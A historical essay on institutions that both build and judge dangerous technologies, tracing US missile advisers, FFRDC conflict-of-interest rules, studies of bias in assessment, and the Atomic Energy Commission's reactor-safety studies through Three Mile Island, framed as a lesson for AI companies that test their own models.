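# Institutions that both build dangerous technologies and judge their safety: the record of weapons laboratories and what it suggests for AI companies

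## How builders came to assess their own risks, and how that can affect a finding

A dual-role institution both develops a technology and assesses its risks or performance. The American nuclear weapons laboratories are among the best documented examples. The physicists and engineers who design warheads there also advise the government on whether those warheads are safe and will work. Since the 1950s, dual-role institutions have also judged nuclear power reactors, the health effects of radiation, a proposed X-ray laser for missile defense, an Army troop carrier and the software of missile interceptors. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do something comparable when they test their own models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

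Builders who assess the risks of their own weapons have a stake in the answer and may slant it. Governments keep relying on them because the people who understand a new weapon are usually the ones building it. In a young field, nobody else has run the experiments. Secrecy then keeps most outsiders away, because a scientist without a security clearance cannot see the design or the test data and may not know that there is a question to ask.

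The first American intercontinental missiles are a good example. In February 1954 the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, a panel of scientists advising the Air Force, urged a much faster program. According to a declassified document released by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, the military situation was urgent and neither industry nor the Air Force had enough expertise of its own to manage the technical side of such a program. So the Air Force had scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research laboratories brought together in a new private firm, the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation. This solved the shortage of expertise but created a conflict of interest that Congress and the Air Force did not resolve until 1960.

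### Three kinds of institution, and who pays them

The federal government supplied nearly all the money. It spent about $100 million a year on research and development before the Second World War and $1.1 billion in fiscal 1950, according to the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell. The report put expected spending for fiscal 1963 at $12.4 billion. Institutions outside the government did about 80 percent of the work.

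Some of those institutions were laboratories that the government owned and a contractor ran. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the country's nuclear weapons and later both promoted and regulated nuclear power, took over the wartime atomic laboratories under this arrangement and added others. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two design laboratories, work on the nuclear parts of warheads, while Sandia does the engineering for most of the other parts. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, and an industrial company ran Sandia. The AEC paid for all three, as the Department of Energy does today.

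A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research body funded mainly by the government and run by a university, nonprofit or company under rules meant to keep its advice objective. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory began under an Air Force contract to work on continental air defense. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, at the California Institute of Technology, did rocket research for the Army and later designed spacecraft for NASA. The agency that pays for such work and usually sets its scope is called the sponsor.

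Nonprofit engineering contractors, such as the Aerospace Corporation and the MITRE Corporation, grew with Air Force funding. They sell what the Air Force called systems engineering and technical direction, which means working out what a missile or radar network has to do, checking that parts from different manufacturers fit together, and telling the agency whether the manufacturers' work is good enough. An early-1960s article in Air & Space Forces Magazine listed eight defense nonprofits, some of them engineering bodies like these and others, like the RAND Corporation, mainly concerned with analysis.

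These categories overlap because some describe who owns the buildings, others which legal rules apply, and others what work is done inside. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) describes itself as a nonprofit that operates an FFRDC. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are both FFRDCs and government-owned laboratories.

A nonprofit research center has no shareholders, but it still needs a customer. In *Fees Allowed Nonsponsored Not-for-Profit Organizations by Various Government Agencies*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, described government-sponsored nonprofits as organizations whose sponsoring agency had taken on responsibility for giving them enough work. This arrangement is comfortable for a research center, but makes it depend heavily on one agency's goodwill.

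### From Ramo-Wooldridge to the Aerospace Corporation

Ramo-Wooldridge started as the Air Force's technical adviser on the Atlas missile, and its duties later extended to Titan and Thor. It oversaw the firms that built the engines, airframes and guidance systems, but its founders also wanted to make hardware. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Air Force barred the company from producing hardware for the missiles it supervised.

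That became harder to sustain as the company grew. In 1958 it merged with Thompson Products, a manufacturer that had backed it financially, to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later TRW. Simon Ramo, one of the two founders, became president of a separate subsidiary for the missile advisers, Space Technology Laboratories, but it still belonged to a manufacturer.

Members of Congress objected, and the House Committee on Government Operations reported on the matter in 1959. One problem was that an adviser whose parent company makes hardware may, knowingly or not, steer the customer toward things the parent can sell. Another was that an adviser that oversees other manufacturers learns their designs, costs and troubles, which are very valuable to a competitor. A manufacturer can fairly object to sharing this information with a rival's subsidiary, even if the subsidiary gives honest advice and never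 misuses what it learns.

In 1960 the Air Force sponsored the founding of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, to take over much of the advisory work. Space Technology Laboratories stayed with its parent and later competed for hardware contracts. The Aerospace Corporation had no hardware to sell, but it still depended on the Air Force.

Two years later, the Bell Report brought the wider problem before President Kennedy. According to the report, companies wanted research contracts partly for the know-how and partly because a firm that had done the research would be in a preferred position for the production contract that followed. Many had no other market. According to Bureau of the Budget figures, military sales in 1958 made up 5 percent of General Motors' business and 99.2 percent of the Martin Company's, which built the Titan missile.

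The Bell Report noted wide agreement that a firm with a contract for technical advice should not seek a contract to develop or supply any major item on which it had advised. This standard reflects the lesson of Ramo-Wooldridge. The report said other standards were still missing, and recommended that each agency with substantial research contracts write a code of conduct in consultation with the Attorney General.

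They put at least as much weight on the government's own ability to judge what it was buying. Full-time officials had to control the programs, and they needed enough scientific skill to weigh specialists' advice and evaluate the results. Yet the signatories saw "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's own laboratories, partly because contractors could pay more and were hiring the scarce scientists whom the government needed to check their work.

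The Bell Report's fundamental conclusion, that the government should go on relying heavily on contracts, deserves some suspicion because it was a judgment by sponsors on their own way of doing business. The officials whom Kennedy asked to take part included the heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the AEC, which together expected to spend $10.9 billion of the $12.4 billion in the fiscal 1963 estimate. The officials may well have been right, since it is hard to see who else could have done the work by then. The government did continue to rely on contracts. GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969) gives an estimate of $17.3 billion for federal research and development that year, with about the same share going to outside organizations.

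### The rule for research centers today

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services, sets the current standard for FFRDCs. Under *Part 35*, an FFRDC has more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive data and trade secrets, and to government staff and facilities. In return, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free of organizational conflicts of interest (situations in which an organization's other business could bias its advice), and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency.

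Several further provisions give those duties some force:

- An FFRDC may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies, and may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation allows it.
- A company may run an FFRDC, but only as an autonomous organization or a separately identifiable unit.
- The agreement with the sponsor lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review the center, including its ability to keep its objectivity and independence.
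- When it sets up a center, the sponsor must make sure that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work adequately and objectively.

The government is rewording the regulation but has barely changed its substance. In 2025 it issued a plainer version that moves the FFRDC provisions to a new subpart, 35.4, and keeps the duties of objectivity, independence, freedom from conflicts and disclosure. A law firm's marked-up comparison, *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), shows the old and new texts side by side. Virtually all agencies have adopted the government's 2025 model texts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The council that maintains the regulation published a proposed permanent rewrite of Part 35 on September 18, 2026, with comments due October 19.

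Given this history, section 35.017 is a rule for the Ramo-Wooldridge problem. It gives a center access to other companies' secrets but bars it from exploiting them commercially. It is much weaker on conflicts between a center and its sponsor. The sponsor funds the center, defines its mission, receives its disclosures and decides every five years whether it has stayed objective. If the sponsor also runs the program under assessment and wants it to succeed, nothing in the section gives the decision about objectivity to anyone else. Officials have nevertheless pointed to FFRDC status as proof of independence. The requirement for in-house government expertise could help, but it depends on expertise that the Air Force lacked in 1954 and that Bell and his colleagues saw the government losing in 1962.

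### Six points at which a double role can affect a finding

An institution's double role as builder and judge can affect a safety assessment at several points, from the first request for a study to the career of the person who wrote it. The term "conflict of interest" is too general for working out what went wrong, or right, in a particular assessment. The examples here are invented.

1. The question asked. The study covers "Does it meet the specification?" and leaves out "Is it safe?"
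2. The data used. Eight good test firings count, and two failures become "practice runs."
3. The assumptions. The enemy sends no decoys.
4. The wording. "Two cracked valves" becomes "minor wear."
5. Who may read the result. Six people have clearance for the annex with the bad news.
6. What happens to the author. The skeptic's budget shrinks the next spring.

A result can be made misleading at most of these points without anybody writing a false sentence. A study of whether a missile meets its specification can be correct in every line and still give a general the wrong idea if the specification left out decoys. This makes the question and the assumptions harder to check than the data, since a careful reader with access to the test records can find two missing firings but has no record to consult for a question that nobody asked.

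Restricting who can read a study affects who can act on its finding and whether anyone with a different interest can check it. The finding itself may be unchanged, and the classified version may be entirely candid. The treatment of the author comes too late to alter the study that caused the trouble, but it may affect the next one, which a colleague will write after seeing what happened. This effect is hard to prove, partly because it appears only in later work and partly because the paperwork is the same whether a laboratory cuts a critic's budget because of the criticism or because the work was poor.

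### Errors that come from habit, and confidence that comes from distance

Self-interest is one source of bias in technical judgments about weapons. Two scholars who have studied the subject closely offer other explanations, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) is a history of how American nuclear planners treated fire. The atomic bombs of 1945 burned much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yet according to a summary of the book by CISAC, Eden's research center at Stanford, US war planners counted only blast damage for more than half a century, although mass fire from modern weapons often does more harm over a wider area, and does so predictably.

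Eden's explanation is what she calls an organizational frame. By the definition Hughes quotes in a review for *Social Studies of Science*, a frame determines "what counts as problems, how problems are represented," which strategies an organization will use to solve them, and what a solution must look like. The Air Force had a blast frame, which Eden traces in *Whole World on Fire* to the doctrine of precision bombing before the Second World War, when planners wanted to know how much explosive force would knock down a particular factory. They built up data, formulas and specialists for that purpose. Nobody did the same for fire, so it seemed too uncertain to predict and therefore received little of the research that might have made it predictable.

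Self-interest could also explain the error. If planners leave out fire, each warhead appears to destroy less, so a fixed list of targets seems to need more warheads, which would suit anyone who wanted a larger arsenal. But the focus on blast is older than the bomb, and expert communities outside the military had the same lopsided skills, both of which favor Eden's account. An outside reviewer from one of those communities would probably have overlooked fire damage too. The focus on blast could change, though, and Eden also describes how predictions of fire damage nearly entered war planning in the early 1990s.

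The reviewer in Physics Today criticized her physics, objecting that the book's opening comparison of fire and blast uses weapons that explode at ground level, which reduces the reach of the blast. A higher burst would produce a much larger radius of blast damage, so the gap between the two effects depends partly on the case she picked. The objection affects how large the omission was, but it leaves her account of why planners made it mostly intact, because they would still have left out fire damage even if the effect was smaller.

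For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the University of Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the people who had designed, managed and criticized the systems. He found that certainty about a missile's accuracy varied with a person's distance from the work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew about the judgment calls behind them and had some doubts. People who were committed to the program but didn't produce the figures, such as managers and users, had the fewest doubts. People who stood outside the program or favored a rival technology, such as the bomber, had the most. MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty and called the dip in the middle the certainty trough. The curve is a sketch of a pattern in his interviews and doesn't plot measured values.

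On MacKenzie's account, the program manager who briefs Congress from the designers' summary is likely to be more confident than the designers themselves, so self-interest can't fully explain confidence in a technology. Even if the designers include their doubts in an assessment, those doubts can be lost as it moves up through the organization. Nor does the pattern give special authority to the people furthest from the design work, since those promoting a rival technology have interests too.

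A wrong or overconfident finding from an institution that assesses its own technology can have at least three sources. If the source is interest, the errors should favor what the sponsor wants and change when the sponsor changes. If it is a frame, the errors should persist under a new sponsor and also appear among outsiders with the same training. If it is distance from the work, what officials told others should differ from what the technical staff wrote. The three can mix, and the surviving documents are often not enough to tell them apart.

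### A measurement from medicine

Weapons assessments are too few and too secret for anyone to count how often a builder's findings favor the builder. Such a count is possible in medicine, because companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs and devices, while governments, universities and charities pay for others. The standard reference is by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, and was published by Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways.

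The comparison uses risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means an outcome is equally common in both groups, and a ratio of 1.27 means it is 27 percent more common in the industry group. The 95 percent confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is.

| Outcome, industry compared with other funding | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
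| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | No grade in the summary |

By the first figure, if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favored the product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. That is a real tilt, but many sponsored studies would still not favor the product. The figure for harms is close to useless because its interval runs from far fewer favorable results in industry-sponsored studies to almost three times as many.

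Standard measures of trial quality did not explain the tilt. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between the two groups of studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes for reporting. Industry studies did better on blinding, the practice of hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment (risk ratio 1.25).

The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct, the analysis, selective reporting of good results, and "spin" in the conclusions. Most of these correspond to the less visible parts of a weapons study, which are its question, data, assumptions and wording. The figure of 0.83 is direct evidence on wording because it concerns the match between a study's conclusions and its own results, but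 it rests on only six papers.

The reviewers should have treated the other figures more cautiously. They concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. A company may pay for a large trial mainly when earlier work looks promising, and some of the extra success would then be genuine. The ratios also measure only how often results were favorable, not how favorable they were. Nineteen of the papers had looked at the size of the effects, but they reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine the results.

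Applying the drug-trial numbers to weapons would be a mistake. A drug trial has a standard form and a published report, and there are often other trials of the same drug with different funding. A warhead or missile interceptor may have only one assessment, with one sponsor and a few dozen people allowed to read it.

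## The Atomic Energy Commission's judgment of reactor safety, 1954–1979

For the first twenty years of civilian nuclear power in the United States, the AEC promoted the technology, licensed the plants and paid for much of the research on how they could fail. It had begun as a weapons agency, and peaceful uses at first came second to bombs, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened the field to private companies, largely out of fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead. The act made the growth of a nuclear industry a national goal and made the AEC responsible for protecting the public from its hazards.

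Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety proved incompatible duties for a single agency. Both wrote as staff historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, so they were criticizing their employer's predecessor. They quote Commissioner Willard Libby, who warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could kill nuclear power at birth. Officials also knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry, which gave even the promoters a reason to care about safety. The difficulty was deciding how much safety was enough when nobody had the data.

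The licensing procedure let the AEC put off settling safety questions. A utility needed one permit to build a plant and a second to run it, and the first required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. By the time the remaining questions were answered, the plant might be nearly finished. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental breeder reactor in Michigan, although its panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had serious reservations. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later, two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted because pieces of metal that the builders had installed as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant. The consequences were limited and no coolant leaked.

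The AEC did little research with its own staff. In 1969 it had about 7,200 employees, while its contractors had about 125,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). Nine universities ran Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Phillips Petroleum ran safety experiments at the reactor testing station in Idaho. Oak Ridge learned the risk of depending on one sponsor in 1947, when the AEC decided to concentrate reactor development at another laboratory. Alvin Weinberg, later Oak Ridge's director, wrote in the foreword to Johnson and Schaffer's history of the laboratory that survival had been an overriding concern ever since. All three institutions nevertheless gave the AEC results that it did not want.

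### The Brookhaven accident study and its unpublished update

The first assessment came out of a debate about insurance. Private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for no more than $60 million, and Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would add $500 million. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for both houses, wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The AEC passed the question to Brookhaven.

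The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, appeared in March 1957. Brookhaven's scientists assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In their worst case, a large share of its radioactivity escaped in unfavorable weather and caused up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They thought such an accident very unlikely, with odds between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. By giving a range that spanned a factor of 10,000, they came close to admitting that nobody knew the odds. Congress passed the insurance law with little debate.

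The law covered only reactors licensed before August 1967. In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield asked Commissioner James Ramey, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before seeking an extension of the law, and Ramey agreed. Some AEC officials on the update's steering committee expected less severe estimates because engineers had learned a good deal since 1957.

Brookhaven's team, led by the mechanical engineer Kenneth Downes, disappointed them. Reactors had grown, so the team modeled a larger plant, one that produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity. It declined to estimate probabilities because it lacked data, and it assumed no benefit from safety equipment whose value it considered unproven. One early estimate reached 45,000 deaths. The team soon dropped casualty figures from its draft as too uncertain and too inflammatory, but it still projected $17 billion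 in damage and serious contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers, the upper end being roughly the size of Pennsylvania.

These numbers were awkward for the AEC. If the worst case was mild, nuclear plants hardly needed government insurance, but a frightening one would help opponents of new plants, as well as the coal industry, which was lobbying against nuclear subsidies. An official in the AEC's reactor development division suggested studying "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst imaginable one. William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, complained that Brookhaven had ignored his laboratory's experiments and that the study would be quite harmful to the use of nuclear science, but neither he nor the AEC official got the study's assumptions changed.

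Clifford Beck, the regulatory official in charge, hoped to weigh the damage against a very low probability of an accident, and hired the Planning Research Corporation to calculate that probability. From about 1,500 reactor-years of operation, its analysts could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. A standard calculation for a record with no catastrophes gives the same figure. If the chance per reactor-year is p, the chance of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − p)^1500, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1/500. The figure therefore reflects how short the record was and gives very little information about how dangerous reactors were. A second method, which relied partly on expert judgment, produced a much lower probability. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes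 it as implying that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, whose chairman urged the AEC to send Congress only a brief statement. Commissioner John Palfrey objected at first but later went along. He had told his colleagues that the AEC was considering reactors near cities because it trusted their safety equipment, while also maintaining that manufacturers could not bear the risk without government insurance. Holding back the study, he argued, would make this position look worse. On June 18, 1965, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the consequences of a major accident could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but he gave no figures. Ramey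 persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, an opponent of a reactor planned in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated."

The AEC's interest in promoting nuclear power affected how the result was worded and who could read it, but not the calculations, which Downes and his colleagues defended for months. Walker grants that Seaborg's letter was accurate as far as it went and that the drafts contained no discovery that reactor engineers needed. He still calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised," because the AEC consulted the industry while misleading the public about a study that many people knew of. That October, Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study. The agency later refused a request for it from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but released it in 1973 after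 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. By then the figure of 45,000 deaths was news partly because the AEC had withheld it for eight years.

### Emergency cooling and the Idaho tests

The update had rested on a containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, that happened to have a hole in it. In 1966, reviewers of two large plants, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, realized that a melted core might break through an intact one. From then on the case for reactor safety depended heavily on emergency core cooling, a backup that has to work in roughly this sequence:

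1. A large pipe breaks. The cooling water is hot and under high pressure, so much of it flashes to steam and rushes out through the break. Engineers call this the blowdown.
2. The chain reaction stops when the water is gone, but radioactive decay continues to produce a few percent of the normal heat. This is enough to melt the fuel.
3. The emergency system sprays or floods the core with fresh water, which must arrive before the fuel's metal tubes, the cladding, become too hot.
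4. If the water is late, the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat and flammable hydrogen, and it makes the metal brittle.
5. Swollen tubes can block the water, and shattered ones can let the core collapse into a heap that water cannot cool.

No one had tried emergency cooling in a real reactor accident. An AEC task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge reviewed the evidence. Six of its members came from industry and five from research bodies that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the advisory committee that a group with these members might be too optimistic, and he and a minority considered dissenting. In its October 1967 report, the task force acknowledged that containment could fail after a meltdown but expressed confidence in the existing cooling designs. The AEC published the report with a press release that did not indicate its contents, and removed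 the report number, which made copies harder to find.

The regulatory staff and the advisory committee wanted experiments, but the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, under Milton Shaw, controlled the money. The division's main task was to develop the breeder reactor, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee favored. When budgets tightened, Shaw moved funds toward the breeder. Spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The most important project, a test reactor in Idaho called LOFT that would undergo a deliberate loss of coolant, fell years behind schedule.

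Shaw was only partly to blame. Phillips Petroleum managed the project poorly, and changing its purpose to test emergency cooling meant redesigning the reactor. Shaw's insistence on strict construction standards added delay, though he reasonably argued that a failed valve could ruin the experiment. Manufacturers thought much of the research was unnecessary, and the Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

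In November and December 1970, Idaho researchers ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They drained the cooling water and injected the emergency supply, but steam pressure held it back, and about 90 percent flowed out through a break in the rig without reaching the core. The tests did not show that a power reactor's system would fail, because the rig had one cooling loop and a commercial plant has two to four, which give the water other paths to the core. But the AEC's computer models had not predicted the result, and the agency was relying on such models to judge every plant.

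A second problem was the cladding, which manufacturers maintained would survive up to 2,700°F. In experiments at Oak Ridge, it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. It could also swell by more than 100 percent, compared with a maximum of 60 percent in industry's tests.

Stephen Hanauer, a former nuclear engineering professor who led the AEC's internal review, then learned that the Idaho team had taken its rig apart to build a better one and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs. The AEC tried to keep the results private and at first withheld them even from the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on May 26, 1971.

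A few weeks later, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria. Calculations for each plant had to show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F in a loss-of-coolant accident and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. Designers also had to assume, in line with the Idaho result, that all emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost. Some plants would have to cut power by an estimated 2 to 8 percent. These were real restrictions, and industry resented them, but Walker concludes that the AEC acted so fast mainly for political reasons. Licensing boards were about to meet, Congress was about to hold hearings, and doubts about reactor safety could threaten the breeder, which President Nixon had just endorsed.

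### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The criteria did not reassure the people who had done the experiments. Cottrell, who six years earlier had thought Brookhaven's study too pessimistic, wrote to the AEC that his staff at Oak Ridge doubted that a 2,300°F limit would keep cladding from becoming brittle in all conditions. Members of Hanauer's group disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, went much further, calling emergency cooling "likely to fail."

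The AEC opened a public hearing on the criteria in January 1972. It ran until July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. A coalition of sixty citizens' groups represented the critics and faced the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers and a consortium of eighteen utilities. The board taking the evidence consisted of AEC employees, according to Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974). The agency's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC's chairman in a letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should have their advice only as written reports representing a consensus.

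The most damaging testimony came from people the AEC employed or funded. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied fuel-rod failure at Oak Ridge, testified that he had doubts about the criteria and, under questioning, named colleagues in the laboratories and the AEC who shared his doubts. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, of the AEC's regulatory staff, repeated at the hearing what they had argued internally, that knowledge of the cooling systems was too uncertain to support the criteria. Wellock writes that opponents accused the agency of stifling staff dissent. *Science* reported on the hearing under the headline "At the AEC the Way of the Dissenter Is Hard" (cited in an Idaho National Laboratory history).

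Financial dependence had clearly not stopped laboratory staff from raising doubts about safety. Researchers facing layoffs did stand to gain from keeping safety questions open, but the doubts matched their measurements, and some came from Rosen and Colmar, who worked in licensing rather than research.

The AEC continued to license plants during the hearing. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) describes one example, the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The Union of Concerned Scientists tried to challenge the cooling criteria in the plant's licensing case, but the licensing board ruled the challenge moot because the national hearing would deal with it. Pilgrim got its operating license in September 1972, ten months before the hearing ended. The court found this lawful and upheld the license. In a later case about the same issue, summarized in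 the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the same court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power output.

The AEC announced its final criteria in December 1973. It lowered the maximum allowed cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and limited oxidation at any point to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness. Both changes addressed the brittleness that Oak Ridge had measured. After eighteen months of argument, the changes were modest and fell well short of the halt in licensing critics had asked for. That same year Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chairman, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw left the agency.

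The AEC could reasonably defend its engineering. Its staff had made owners improve the cooling systems of plants under construction, had opposed reactors in big cities, and had refused General Electric's request to relax containment rules in return for better emergency cooling. Its calculations assumed that the largest pipe would break completely, which was unlikely. Nobody showed that the cooling failure seen in the small Idaho tests was likely in a full-size plant. When LOFT finally ran with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The Union of Concerned Scientists had correctly pointed out how little the AEC knew, but it should not have treated the Idaho result as a forecast.

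The AEC's conduct is harder to defend. It could not have known in 1971 how LOFT would turn out, because it had let the experiment fall behind schedule. It was also already in a public dispute with two Livermore scientists over low doses of radiation, and trust in it was declining.

### The Rasmussen study

The AEC had meanwhile begun a third assessment. In March 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate both the likelihood of accidents and the harm they would do. The general manager hoped that the new study would bury the first assessment, WASH-740, according to notes kept by AEC staff member Tom Murley and used by Wellock. Ramey feared the opposite. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. The commissioners approved the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had done little of the detailed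 analysis, gave them a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million chance per year of a core melt with serious health effects. That September he told Congress that he expected the result to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

His team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along each route to a melted core gives the probability of that route, and adding the results gives the total.

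In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of a break with no working pump is one in 10 million per year. But if both pumps draw on the same power cable, and the cable fails one time in 500, the chance rises to about one in 500,000 per year. A team that misses the cable gets a precise answer that understates the risk by a factor of about twenty.

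The study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. It carries the report number WASH-1400, and the new regulator issued the final version as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its worst case can be set beside the two from Brookhaven:

| Study | Deaths in the worst case | Property damage | Probability per reactor per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WASH-740 (1957) | 3,400 | $7 billion | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion |
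| Unpublished update (1964–65) | Up to 45,000 in an early estimate | $17 billion | No agreed figure |
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 3,300, soon after the accident | $14 billion | About 1 in a billion |

Most readers of the Reactor Safety Study saw only its executive summary. The summary estimated that, with 100 plants running, an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 5 billion, and that the plants were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people.

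The charts behind the meteor comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team explained in a footnote that it had no comparable data on later deaths from other hazards. The omission made a large difference. In the same summary, the team predicted that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancer deaths a year, declining over a few decades, which probably means thousands in all. It put the chance of any accident with ten or more early deaths lower, at one in 3 million, so the charts would count fewer than ten deaths for the one-in-a-million accident.

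The team's estimate of the chance of a core melt was less reassuring and received less attention. It was one in 20,000 per reactor per year (one in 17,000 in the 1974 draft), or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. That was roughly fifty times the one in a million that nuclear experts had long repeated. The team calculated that most melts would harm few people, because containment would hold back or delay the radioactivity. Small leaks, operator errors and single faults that disabled several systems unexpectedly contributed more to the chance of a melt than the large pipe break on which the 1972 hearing had concentrated. The AEC had commissioned the study largely for public relations, but the results showed that its own experts had been worrying about the wrong accidents.

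Scientists outside the agency attacked the report, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review it. The group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it concluded that the uncertainty in the risk estimates was much greater than Rasmussen's team had stated, so nobody could tell whether the true risk was higher or lower. It also criticized the report's peer review and said the executive summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

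### The split, and Three Mile Island

By then the AEC no longer existed. It had separated its regulators from its promoters within the agency in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. In 1973 it asked Congress to separate them by law. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and on January 19, 1975, about 1,970 regulatory employees moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while 6,320 others went to a new energy research agency.

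The new regulator let outsiders examine an awkward study and then publicly accepted their criticism, which the AEC had avoided doing with the Brookhaven update. But it had issued the executive summary under its own name nine months after becoming independent, and it took more than three years to withdraw its support.

Two months after the withdrawal, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and reduced the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

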